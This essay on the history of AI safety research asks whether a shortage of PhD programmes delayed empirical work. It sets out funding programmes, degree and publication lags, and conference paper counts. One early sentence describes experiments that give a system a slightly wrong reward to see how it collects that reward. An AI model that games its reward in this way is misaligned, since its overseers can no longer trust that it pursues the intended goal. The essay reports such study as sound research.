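# Did the lack of a PhD pipeline delay empirical AI safety? The evidence from timing

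## What is the claim, and what can dates say about it?

AI safety is research that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Much of it deals with alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls a system aligned if what it does matches what some chosen party values, whether that party is one individual, an organisation or humanity as a whole.

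Researchers have approached AI safety in two ways. Empirical work runs experiments on machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. For example, an experimenter might train a system on a slightly wrong reward and record what it does to collect that reward. Foundational work uses mathematics and argument to study idealised agents, without experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was long the main centre for foundational work. In a July 2016 post, quoted in a comment on the forum essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, MIRI described its principle as starting with the long-term problems that people understand least. It contrasted this with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, who started from the problems easiest to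 find in existing systems and described their focus as "the empirical study of practical safety problems".

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, began its rise around 2012, but safety experiments on it stayed rare for years afterwards. One explanation is that almost no PhD programme before about 2016 prepared anyone to work on AI safety, and a field without trained people does not run many experiments. But a PhD takes five years or more, so students who entered new programmes between 2015 and 2018 would mostly have finished between 2020 and 2023, or later. If the lack of these graduates caused the delay, their full effect on the number of experiments should appear only then.

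### The field before 2016

In 2014 two organisations did nearly all the work on AI safety: MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them that year, FHI mostly on broad questions of strategy and MIRI on a technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning. The estimate leaves out computer scientists who worked on neighbouring problems, such as proving that software meets its specification, but didn't see themselves as part of AI safety. That omission matters for any argument about a shortage of researchers.

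In 2015, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed the field in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It listed five small institutes, three of them too new to have a budget figure, and found that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. It also wondered whether a philanthropist could help by paying for PhD programmes. A year later, in a post for Open Philanthropy with the same title, Karnofsky reported fairly little overlap between the staff of the safety institutes and people experienced in mainstream AI research.

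Few academics other than Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, worked on AI safety. *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant for Russell's new centre, says that Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on reducing risks from AI. AI Impacts counted seven research fellows at MIRI, the largest research group, at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind had perhaps three or four full-time equivalents on technical safety, most of whom had only just arrived. In May 2018, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), written at the Australian National University, still called the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a human can) an "emerging field".

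### What a PhD pipeline supplies

A PhD pipeline is the route by which universities admit doctoral students in a subject, supervise and fund them, and send them on to work in it. It teaches students the skills they need, and some of them will be supervising students of their own in ten years. It also gives the subject standing, which AI safety had little of. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Doctoral students who chose the subject in those years were taking a career risk.

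There are also successors, the people who carry a subject on when its founders stop. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives an example of a working pipeline: in the academic year 2020–21, Russell's centre was funding and training 25 to 30 PhD students, and its alumni had taken posts at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind.

The pipeline explanation is the view that empirical safety came late because too few people had the training to do it. Spelled out, it runs:

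1. Safety experiments on deep learning call for skills that take years to acquire.
2. People mostly acquire them during a doctorate, under a supervisor who knows the subject.
3. Before about 2016 almost no supervisor worked on AI safety, so almost no student could take it up.
4. Too few people were therefore able to run the experiments.
5. The experiments came later than they would have come with programmes in place.

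The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one, because machine-learning departments were training many people in deep learning for other purposes. Any of them could become a switcher, a researcher trained in another subject who moves to AI safety. How much this weakens the explanation depends on how strongly one states it.

The strong version of the claim is that nobody could do the experiments without people trained specifically for them. Taken literally, this already failed by 2017. That year, in the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), then in charge of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area, judged that academic machine learning already contained people with the skills that alignment research needed. Dewey also pointed to research that the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind had just published together, in which people rated an AI system's behaviour and the system learned from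 the ratings. A student admitted in 2015 would have been about two years into a doctorate by then. A defender can fall back on a weaker claim, that knowing which safety experiments are worth running is a separate skill from running them. The commenters on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* disagree about this. The essay assumes that general AI research skills transfer fairly well to alignment, while one critic doubts that senior academics would have anything useful to teach about it.

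The moderate version is that there were fewer experiments and they came later. No single early paper can refute this, because it is a claim about quantity. It is also more believable but harder to test, because one has to compare how much research the available switchers could have produced with how much they did.

The supervisory version of the claim is that the field lacked professors, and without them there could be no students, however many young people were interested. Dewey called this a problem of "chickens and eggs", because a research field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they meet. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by a machine-learning professor, describes a phase around 2020 when students wanted to do alignment and their professors told them it was a waste of time. The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*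 also allows that the main bottleneck may be a lack of experienced researchers able to mentor. But professors are not indispensable if companies can train people on the job. One reply to the post objects that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what individual parts of a neural network do, had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at the companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

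In the supervisory version of the claim, the length of the delay depends on where supervisors come from. An established professor who takes an interest in safety can admit a student the following autumn. A new professor trained in the field first needs a doctorate, usually some postdoctoral years, and then a job, and their first student needs another five years to finish. If that process started in 2015, the first student would finish in about 2027.

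### The rival explanations

According to the framing explanation, early researchers thought about the problem in a way that made experiments on deep learning seem irrelevant. This is consistent with MIRI's preference for the least understood problems and with a remark in *AGI safety from first principles* that early work tends to be less relevant to modern machine learning.

The funding explanation is that there was little money for staff and computing power, which research typically requires, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, offered grants from a $10 million donation. Open Philanthropy reports that about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million, which suggests that money was scarcer than willing researchers.

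According to the capability-trend explanation, empirical safety came when AI systems became capable enough for researchers to study the problems and for companies to care about them. The professor in *Diary of a Doomer* dates the surge of interest to 2020, when language models (deep-learning systems that learn to produce text) made alignment commercially valuable.

Any one of these factors might have been the binding constraint, the one in such short supply that adding more of the others would have changed nothing. The binding constraint might also have changed over the years.

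### What dates can test

Between 2015 and 2018, funders started grants, centres and fellowships to bring doctoral students into AI safety. These programmes allow a rough test of the claim that a shortage of trained people held the field back. If the claim is right, progress should have sped up after a lag, meaning the time between a cause, such as a student's admission, and its effect, such as a published paper.

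Suppose a region short of doctors opens a medical school in 2015, with 100 places a year and a five-year course. Some years later the region has many more doctors, and the school's founders claim the credit. The first thing to check is the order of events. If the number of doctors began to climb in 2017, the school cannot have started the climb, whatever it added later. Spacing is a stricter test. The first cohort, the students who entered in 2015, graduates in 2020, so a rise that begins in 2020 or 2021 fits the claim, but one that begins in 2028 needs a further explanation. The third test is the shape of the rise. The school adds up to 100 doctors a year, which produces a steady slope, so a jump of 600 in a single year looks more like the effect of a new hospital that hired from abroad. The last test is size. By the end of 2025 the school has produced at most 600 doctors, so if the region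 has gained 2,000, most of them came from somewhere else, even if the timing is perfect.

Unlike medical students, who cannot practise before qualifying, doctoral students can publish well before they finish the degree. Testing the claim therefore requires a lag distribution, which describes how one cohort's output is spread over the years after entry. A wide spread blurs both spacing and shape. The remedies could also work quickly. Dewey argued that paying for PhD students made sense even if advanced AI was near, because the money would reach people who already had many of the necessary skills. Growth in 2018 would thus count against the idea that the field was waiting for newly trained graduates, but it would not show that the grants had no effect.

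Size is also tricky to judge because the field was so small. The class of 2018 in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) had seven PhD students. Seven would be negligible in a field of hundreds, but it was as many research fellows as MIRI had in total less than two years before.

Bioethics went through something similar, and its dates are better known. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser traces the subject to institutes that philanthropists helped to found around 1970. One of them, the Kennedy Institute, had 55 graduate students within three years. A 1983 survey of more than 400 American hospitals found ethics committees in only 4.3 per cent; by 1985 the share was 60 per cent. The order and spacing of these dates would fit the idea that the new graduates caused the rise, but its shape does not, since no training programme multiplies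 its output by fourteen in two years. According to the account Muehlhauser quotes, the rise happened because a presidential commission urged hospitals to set up committees and published a model bill for doing so. The earlier work still helped, because the field had experts and textbooks ready when hospitals and medical schools wanted them. Many of those first experts had switched into the field from theology and philosophy.

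AI safety may have followed the same course. Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, divides the field's history into conceptual groundwork before 2016, a build-up of skills from about 2016 to 2021, and a "talent conversion" from 2022, when AI drew wide attention and a prepared community could put newcomers to work. If that is right, an outside event determined when the field grew and earlier training affected how much it grew, so the dates alone would make the training look irrelevant.

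Language models became impressive in the early 2020s, which is also about five years after 2015–2018. Growth in the field during those years would therefore fit the pipeline and capability-trend explanations equally well. This makes timing more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing between those that remain, and even its use for ruling them out is limited. If the field grew after 2020 without many new PhDs, that would not show it could have done so in 2013, when the tools were cruder and there were fewer people to switch into it.

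Saying that empirical AI safety was delayed also means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If Berkeley had opened its centre in 2006 instead of 2016, the first graduates would have finished around 2011, just before deep learning took off, with training in methods that much of the field was about to drop. They might have retrained quickly and been running safety experiments on neural networks by 2013, or they might have joined MIRI and done mathematics. In the first case, the missing pipeline delayed the field by several years, and in the second, hardly at all. Both guesses are consistent with the same published papers, so the dates of those papers can't show which is right.

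## What was done from 2015 on to bring PhD students into AI safety?

Between 2015 and 2018, funders committed about $14 million to programmes that could bring doctoral students into AI safety, and about $20 million more by 2022. Nearly all of it came from Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, whose donation paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants. Little of the early money went to people just starting a doctorate, so it is hard to choose a date to count from.

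### The 2015 research grants

The Future of Life Institute held the field's first formal grant competition in the first half of 2015. The competition's stated aim was to support research on making AI systems robust and beneficial (*Grants RFP Overview*, 2015). Students would take part mainly if a winning professor hired them.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams would share about $7 million over up to three years, with most starting by September 2015. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. One grant of $1.5 million went to Nick Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy, and four more, worth about $450,000 together, paid for conferences and education. That left roughly $5 million for 32 research projects. Some were in law or economics, but the winners also included computer scientists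 who had students they could assign to such work, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State.

Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 of the money, reviewed the results after a year and a half. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, but not how many students the money paid for. The staff were surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. These ran for three years on an average budget of around $60,000 a year, which is less than the staff would expect one graduate student to cost.

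The same review can be used to estimate roughly how many doctoral students the competition supported. Of the 37 grants, six were for policy and strategy, two went to a rationality-training organisation and its summer programme, and eight went to people or organisations in effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good, to which many of the early safety institutes had ties) who might well have done similar work anyway. If each of the remaining 21 paid for most of one doctoral student, the competition supported about twenty students for three years. This figure is a guess and probably too high.

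Some of those students may not have really worked on safety. Open Philanthropy's staff became more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but continued research the applicants would have done anyway.

Deep learning also got less than its share. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), written while Open Philanthropy was still part of that charity evaluator, staff explained that the organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions then dropped out, and the staff thought the pressure on budgets might partly explain why the funded projects included so little deep learning. The competition therefore did least for the kind of research whose late arrival needs explaining. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the institute another $100,000, mainly to run a further call for technical proposals,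 according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.)

### What Open Philanthropy thought was missing

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, set out the case for spending on AI risk. Much of the near-term goal was to get more people thinking about the problem, particularly those with strong technical backgrounds. One kind of grant he had in mind was "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes to produce people who knew machine learning deeply and understood the risks well.

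Karnofsky attributed the scarcity of such people not to the lack of a pipeline but to AI and machine learning as a field, which "culturally and institutionally" gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. Open Philanthropy had just held 25 conversations with AI researchers, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private labs. They could have run safety experiments but had no particular reason to, and most had not spent much time on the subject. Fewer were strongly sceptical than the staff had expected, though a few high-profile researchers whom the staff suspected of being sceptics declined to talk.

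Karnofsky also described a shortage of ideas, or at least of agreed problems. Open Philanthropy was still working with technical advisers to identify the most important concrete challenges, and hoped to offer substantial funding for them once it had done so. It had few grants ready to make, and was shorter of senior staff time than of money.

A year later Dewey, who saw this as a chicken-and-egg problem, put more weight on supervisors. Until then Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors, which took long conversations because its research interests were "a little bit unusual and a little bit difficult to communicate about". Dewey now wanted to fund students directly as well, expecting many good ideas to come from people who started thinking about the problems early in their careers.

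Both described a shortage of people thinking about safety, in a field that had plenty of skilled researchers. Neither argued that a new generation had to go through graduate school before anyone could do the work. But Dewey's point about professors still supports the supervisory version of the pipeline explanation.

### The centre at Berkeley

The largest early grant went to professors who could already supervise PhD students. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Russell with seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy's staff hoped the centre would make AI safety easier to learn about and to choose as a career, give researchers already working on it more time to do so, and establish it within mainstream machine learning. They also noted that successful philanthropists had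 very often built new fields by funding academic centres. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5–2 million Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year.

American universities choose their doctoral students in the winter before they start, so the first class CHAI could recruit once it was running entered in autumn 2017. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) reported roughly 25 PhD students as of September 2020 and described the six who came to study with him and Anca Dragan that autumn as a record intake. The two therefore took on at most five students between them in any earlier autumn, and at most ten in 2017 and 2018 combined.

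The intake of graduate students seems to have peaked in 2020, even though more money was arriving. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counted eight new graduate students and six finished PhDs between July 2020 and December 2021. If the eight include the six from autumn 2020, only two joined in 2021. The same report repeats the 2020 headcount of 25 word for word, so that figure is not a fresh count. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) recorded two new graduate students and four finished PhDs over the year to April 2023. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*, Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021 it renewed its support with a five-year grant, partly to expand student training. Good Ventures lists the grant as $11,955,246, a figure it last updated in 2024.

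CHAI's first successes were students who switched to AI safety during their PhDs, not students it had admitted. Russell lists Dorsa Sadigh, who came into contact with CHAI from another Berkeley lab and finished her PhD in 2017, a year after the centre opened. Jaime Fernández Fisac, who finished in 2019, became interested through a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, before the centre existed. Rohin Shah was studying the theory of programming languages until autumn 2017.

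The centre produced new supervisors. Sadigh went to Stanford, Fisac went to Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021. Russell believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misalignment and CHAI's approach to it. If he was right, no candidate got such a job by talking openly about misalignment until about 2020.

Besides Berkeley's grant, Dewey mentioned a large 2017 grant to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, where more students were due to arrive that autumn. The totals here do not include the Montreal grant.

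### Scholarships, retraining and the fellowship

Open Philanthropy started funding individuals in 2018. It awarded two AI researchers about $159,000 over two years for tuition, living costs and travel during their degrees. The aim was to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". None of these grants came closer to paying for a PhD specifically in AI safety.

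In June, Open Philanthropy made a $150,000 grant to MIRI for stipends and guidance to programmers and other technically skilled people who were considering moving into AI safety (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2018). MIRI expected each person to need three to six months. A doctorate takes at least ten times as long, so if MIRI was roughly right about what these people needed, the lack of a PhD programme was not much of an obstacle for them.

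The Open Phil AI Fellowship was the main programme for doctoral students. It paid towards up to five years of a PhD in machine learning. Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI central to their research. It wanted to support a small group of promising researchers and build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. The table is based on award notices from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its last column counts fellows whose biographies describe them as incoming students.

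| Class | Awarded | Fellows | Applicants | Amount (approx.) | Yet to start their PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | May 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | 1 |
| 2019 | May 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | 1 |
| 2020 | May 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | 0 |
| 2021 | April 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 | 1 |
| 2022 | April 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | more than 1,130 in four years | $9,010,000 | 6 |

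For 2021, the table uses the figures in Good Ventures' notice, five fellows and $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy's notice gives four fellows and $1 million but then lists five people. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows, according to Open Philanthropy.

Over the fellowship's first four years, about one application in 38 succeeded. Applications doubled between 2019 and 2020, and the number of places halved in 2021. The number of applicants is a better measure of demand for funding than of demand for a career in safety, because the fellowship was generous and any good machine-learning student interested in AI's long-term effects might apply. The competition for places is therefore weak evidence that willing students were plentiful and only places were short.

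The programmes of 2015–2018 came to about $14.1 million: $7 million from the Future of Life Institute's competition, $5.6 million for CHAI, $1.2 million for the first class of fellows, and $0.3 million for the scholarships and MIRI's retraining. From 2019 to 2022, the later fellows received $7.8 million and CHAI received $12.2 million, so more than half of the money came after the period in which the remedies are supposed to have begun.

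The number of students is harder to estimate. By the end of 2018 the competition had perhaps supported twenty students, CHAI had recruited up to ten at Berkeley, and there were seven fellows and two scholarship holders, for a total of about forty people. Adding the later classes to this total could count some people twice, because at least three fellows (Smitha Milli, Adam Gleave and Cassidy Laidlaw) were also students at CHAI or of its professors.

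### When does the clock start?

The fellowship provides no clear starting point for measuring the time between dates, because 35 of the 41 fellows had already begun their doctorates when Open Philanthropy chose them.

Some fellows were already well into their PhDs. Open Philanthropy's 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had already built Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, who was a research scientist at DeepMind as well as a student at Oxford. Gleave received the fellowship in April 2022, in the fifth year of a PhD, and had finished the degree by the following spring. But three of the eight fellows in the 2019 class were in their first or second year, according to Open Philanthropy's biographies.

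The timing test has to allow for fellows who were already partway through a PhD. Aditi Raghunathan, a 2018 fellow, was then in the second year of hers and would have been due to finish in about 2021 or 2022. Someone who counted five years from the award would expect the result in 2023, a year or two late. Such fellows could also have published safety experiments within a year or two of the award. But they were going to get their doctorates anyway, so the money added few trained people. It could still change what they worked on or free them from other duties. If it did speed up safety research, that would be stronger evidence that the field had lacked money or attention than that it had lacked training.

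The other complication is that the fellows "are mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers", according to Catherine Olsson, who worked on the programme at Open Philanthropy. She was replying to someone on the Effective Altruism Forum who had described them that way. That person answered that the reason for funding them must then be quite different, and left them out of the argument.

The fellows' biographies support Olsson's account of the early years. Of the seven fellows in 2018, only Felix Berkenkamp, who worked on robots that learn safely, mentioned safety, and none mentioned alignment. In 2022, at least seven of the eleven fellows described their research as aligning AI with human values or intentions, or keeping it safe. Either Open Philanthropy had changed whom it picked or the pool of students had changed, and the awards alone cannot show which.

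If Olsson was right, the fellowship produced at most 41 safety researchers, and the award dates don't show when fellows took up the subject. A fellow may have started working on safety before the award, years after it, or never. Suppose a 2018 fellow spent three years on optimisation theory, then turned to safety in 2021 because language models had become impressive. On a chart, the fellowship would appear to have worked after a three-year lag.

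## How soon does a new PhD student produce research?

A PhD in the United States takes five years or more, but students start research much earlier. A student who entered an American computer science programme in autumn 2016 would typically have finished in mid-2022, and would probably have had a first paper out by 2019. Arguments about the missing pipeline usually treat the full length of the degree as the wait.

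### How long the degree takes

American universities awarded 1,772 doctorates in computer science in 2024. The median recipient finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme and 6.8 years after starting graduate school, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics table from a yearly federal survey of new doctorates.

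The two figures differ because many people do graduate work at another university before their PhD. Someone who takes a two-year master's at one university and works for a year starts a PhD at another with three years on the longer measure and none on the shorter. A master's in the same subject at the same university counts towards both.

For a programme that recruits students to work on AI safety, the shorter measure is the relevant one, because the student can't start work before arriving. On that measure, the median student who entered in autumn 2016 finished in mid-2022, and the median student who entered in autumn 2018 finished in mid-2024. Computing is not especially slow. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* gives 5.6 years for science and engineering overall, 5.3 for engineering and 5.8 for biology.

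Some graduates take much longer than the median. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* looked at people who received computing doctorates between 2004 and 2012. Fewer than 10 per cent had finished within five years of starting graduate school. Three-quarters had finished within ten years and 90 per cent within fourteen, though the slowest had probably taken time off or studied part-time. Even if a funder recruited all its students in a single autumn, their graduations would be spread over most of a decade.

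These figures also leave out everyone who never finished. CRA reports on 17 computing programmes whose students entered between 1992 and 1998. A quarter of those students left within two years, and after ten years only 41.5 per cent had a doctorate, the lowest rate of the fields compared. The dot-com boom was drawing programmers out of university at the time, so the completion rate may have been unusually low. But AI companies could draw students away in 2016 too. A student who leaves for a company's research lab may go on running the same experiments there, so a count of degrees can understate how much a programme contributed to the field.

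A footnote in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that European doctorates take about three years, compared with an average of five in North America and China. If that is roughly right, a European student who entered in 2016 finished in 2019. This matters for the remedies because three of the seven Open Phil AI Fellows of 2018 were at Oxford or ETH Zurich. But all three already had a master's degree, which in America is often part of the 5.7 years, so the gap between the two systems is smaller when counted from the end of the first degree.

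### When the papers start

Doctoral students contribute to a large share of university research before they graduate. Larivière (2011), in *On the shoulders of students?*, matched the names of all 27,393 doctoral students in Quebec between 2000 and 2007 to the journal articles they wrote. In the natural sciences, engineering and health, about 30 per cent of the province's university papers had a doctoral student as an author. Almost all of those papers had other authors too, so students rarely work independently early on and usually help with a project that a more experienced researcher supervises.

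The best evidence on computer science comes from Berkeley, which asks students to complete an exit survey before they receive a PhD. *Differences in STEM doctoral publication by ethnicity, gender and academic field* (Mendoza-Denton, Patt and colleagues, 2017) uses the answers from 1998 to 2013, when 98 per cent of students responded. In electrical engineering and computer science, about four in five had delivered a paper at a national scholarly meeting before finishing. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so this figure is close to the share who had published. It misses students whose co-author gave the talk, and it does not show the year of the talk.

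A survey of other fields gives a better idea of the timing. *Graduate student publishing in the United States* (Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio, 2026) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 1,712 graduate students in six subjects, ranging from physics to political science. Just under half of those in their first or second year had already published at least one peer-reviewed article. The share was nearly 60 per cent in the third year, nearly 70 per cent in the fourth and 80 per cent from the fifth year on. Some of the early articles must date from before the PhD, since the question covered everything a student had ever published and 83 per cent had done research as undergraduates. Still, the answers suggest that many students produce research before they graduate.

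Studies based on journal records tend to find a later start:

- Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, traced people with rare names through publication databases. Among those who graduated between 2001 and 2010, the median first article came one or two years before the degree in chemistry, genetics and psychology, and two years after it in economics.
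- Tuesta, Delgado and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of an Advisor–Advisee Relationship*, studied Brazilian researchers in the exact and earth sciences, a group that includes computer science. The median doctorate there has taken four years since the 1990s, and the first article with the supervisor came on average about a year before the end.
- In Quebec, Larivière found that only 40 per cent of students in the natural sciences and engineering had published an article during their doctorate. Many of them were still partway through when the data ended.

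Such records leave out conference papers, so they date computer science students' first research too late. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* indicates roughly how large the error is.

In that 2018 analysis, authors who published first at a conference and later in a journal took almost four years on average to reach the journal.

Students publish later in some sciences, such as biology. Vale (2015), in *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology*, examined the records of 104 recent biology PhDs at the University of California, San Francisco. They took an average of 6.3 years to get the degree and 6.0 to publish a first paper as lead author. The other studies found shorter times partly because they also count papers on which the student was a minor author. But Vale also describes journals that demand more and more data before accepting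 a paper. If safety experiments on neural networks worked like laboratory biology, the five-year wait for research from new PhD students would be real.

None of these studies measures how long computer science students take to publish a first conference paper. One to three years after entry seems a fair estimate, given how many students in slower-publishing fields have an article by their third year. Some students certainly publish well before they finish the degree. Jurgens identified 1,228 people who started a PhD between 2019 and 2024 and had at least three first-author papers on language processing by 2026. Jurgens selected them for having published that much, so they don't show how quickly the average student publishes, but those who started in 2021 or later had written their three papers before a median student would have graduated.

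A first paper is also only a small part of what a student contributes. *Gender and the Publication Output of Graduate Students* (Pezzoni, Mairesse and colleagues, 2016) followed 933 science and engineering students who graduated from Caltech between 2004 and 2009. The students published an average of 0.86 articles a year with their supervisors, or between four and five over an average doctorate of 5.5 years. They were probably more productive in the later years. Mendoza-Denton and colleagues found in a second Berkeley survey, of students in chemistry and the mathematical, physical and computer sciences, that each further year in the programme multiplied the odds of having submitted a paper in the past year by about 1.7.

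This evidence covers papers on any subject, and a student's first paper may not be about safety. Larivière cites a small Quebec survey in which more than 92 per cent of graduate students had supervisors who helped define their research project. Students in the sciences also tend to choose a supervisor before a subject. A student whose supervisor already works on safety can write their first paper on it, while other students may not write a safety paper until years later, if at all.

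### Three students

Aditi Raghunathan, one of the 2018 fellows, finished a bachelor's degree in 2016 and was in the second year of a PhD at Stanford in May 2018, so the PhD would have started in autumn 2016. By May 2018, Open Philanthropy was describing Raghunathan's interest as making machine-learning systems provably reliable, especially against adversaries who try to make them fail. Many people would count that as safety research, though the word "safety" did not appear in the notice. Raghunathan had settled on this direction within twenty months of starting, about four years before the median student who started that year graduated.

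Adam Gleave started a PhD at Berkeley in 2017 and finished between April 2022 and spring 2023, so the degree took at most about five and a half years. According to Open Philanthropy, by April 2022 Gleave had already shown that an AI system can make an opponent fail by behaving in ways that look random, and had developed methods for checking the reward functions that systems learn. This is the kind of empirical safety work whose late arrival needs explaining, but a count of new safety PhDs would not have included it until Gleave graduated.

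Erik Jenner began research even before starting a PhD at Berkeley in autumn 2022, working with CHAI on reward learning, in which a system infers what people want. At the median pace, Jenner would graduate in mid-2028. Two other 2022 fellows, Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco, had also interned at CHAI before their doctorates.

People like these did their first safety research before they were admitted to a PhD. That counts against the pipeline explanation's claim that people mostly acquire the skills during a doctorate. But Open Philanthropy chose the fellows from a strong pool of applicants, so they were probably faster than most. And an undergraduate in 2014 could not have interned at CHAI, which did not yet exist. CHAI may have helped the field as much by taking interns as by admitting PhD students, and much sooner.

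### The chain of lags

The table follows a programme that opened in August 2016, as CHAI did, and admitted its first students for autumn 2017. The degree date is based on the American median time to complete a PhD. The dates for first papers and the last two stages are estimates, which assume that a graduate takes up to two years to find a post as a professor.

| Stage | Lag | Date | Version of the pipeline explanation that depends on it |
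|---|---|---|---|
| Programme set up | – | August 2016 | All |
| Student admitted | about 1 year | autumn 2017 | All |
| First paper | 1–3 years after entry | 2018–2020 | Strong version, if partly trained students are enough; supervisory version, if established professors take up safety |
| Degree | 5.7 years after entry | mid-2023 | Strong version, if only full training will do; moderate version, since most of a student's papers are out by now |
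| Own group | 0–2 years after the degree | 2023–2025 | Supervisory version, if the field has to train its own professors |
| Own students | first papers 1–3 years after the group starts, degrees after 5.7 | papers 2024–2028, degrees 2029–2031 | Supervisory version, if the field has to train its own professors |

If specific training is indispensable, as in the strong version, the lag depends on how much training is enough. If students become useful at about the time of their first paper, a programme like this one should have produced some experiments by 2020 at the latest. Anyone defending a date of 2023 for the effect has to claim that students cannot do the work until they graduate, and Gleave is a clear counterexample.

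The moderate version is about the number of experiments, so it depends on when students publish most of their papers, not just their first. Students who entered in 2017 would have published most of theirs between about 2019 and 2023. Under this version, we should therefore expect a gradual rise in experiments that starts well before the first students graduate.

The wait varies most in the supervisory version. A professor who already has students can put them on a safety problem without waiting for an admissions round. The Future of Life Institute's winners, some of whom did this, were publishing within a year and a half. Winning over one professor could bring in several students, since Pezzoni and colleagues found that the average PhD student at Caltech worked in a group with six others. The wait is much longer if the field has to train its own professors. At the median pace, a student who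 joined Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CHAI graduate, at MIT in autumn 2021 would finish in mid-2027.

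## When did empirical safety research actually grow?

Papers on AI safety were rare at the leading machine-learning conferences until 2022. Their number doubled in 2023 and nearly quadrupled in 2024. In other records, the growth starts anywhere between 2015 and 2021, mainly because their compilers define safety research differently.

### Papers at the main conferences

The longest consistent count covers the 55,794 papers accepted at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, reliability, ethics, or general capabilities work. The safety class is for research on advanced AI systems and misalignment. The growth columns compare each year with the one before.

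| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share | Growth in safety papers | Growth in accepted papers | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | ×2.9 | ×1.4 | ×2.1 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | ×1.2 | ×1.3 | ×0.9 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | ×1.5 | ×1.1 | ×1.4 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | ×2.1 | ×1.3 | ×1.6 |
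| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | ×3.7 | ×1.3 | ×2.7 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | ×2.0 | ×1.4 | ×1.5 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – | ×1.4 |

The conferences grew 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, but this explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

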